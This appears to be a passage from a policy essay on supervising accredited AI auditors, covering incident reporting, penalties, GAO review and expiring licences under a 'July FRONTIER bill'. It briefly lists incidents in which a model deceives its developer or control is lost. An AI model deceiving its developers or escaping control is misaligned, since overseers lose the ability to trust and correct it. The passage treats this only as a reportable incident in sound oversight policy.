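Incident reports let a government compare an auditor's conclusions with what happened later. If three developers have their models stolen soon after the same firm approved their security, the supervisor should examine that firm's other audits. The July FRONTIER bill covered thefts of model weights, losses of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no actual harm, and the bill cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. Developers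 will be tempted to hide incidents, so the system also needs to penalize concealment heavily and protect employees who report it.

The power to revoke accreditation deters bad work only if the government can accept the consequences of using it. A supervisor should also have smaller penalties, such as barring a firm from taking new clients or from testing for one kind of risk. Somebody also needs to monitor the supervisor's performance. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the AI industry.

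A government can set expiry dates to force regular reviews of a task it has delegated. Like an audit's findings, auditors' licences could expire, perhaps every few years, and so could the law that delegates the task. Legislators would then have to ask what the audits had found before renewing the law. The government should stagger these dates to avoid a queue like the one that formed when the EU made every medical device certifier requalify at once.
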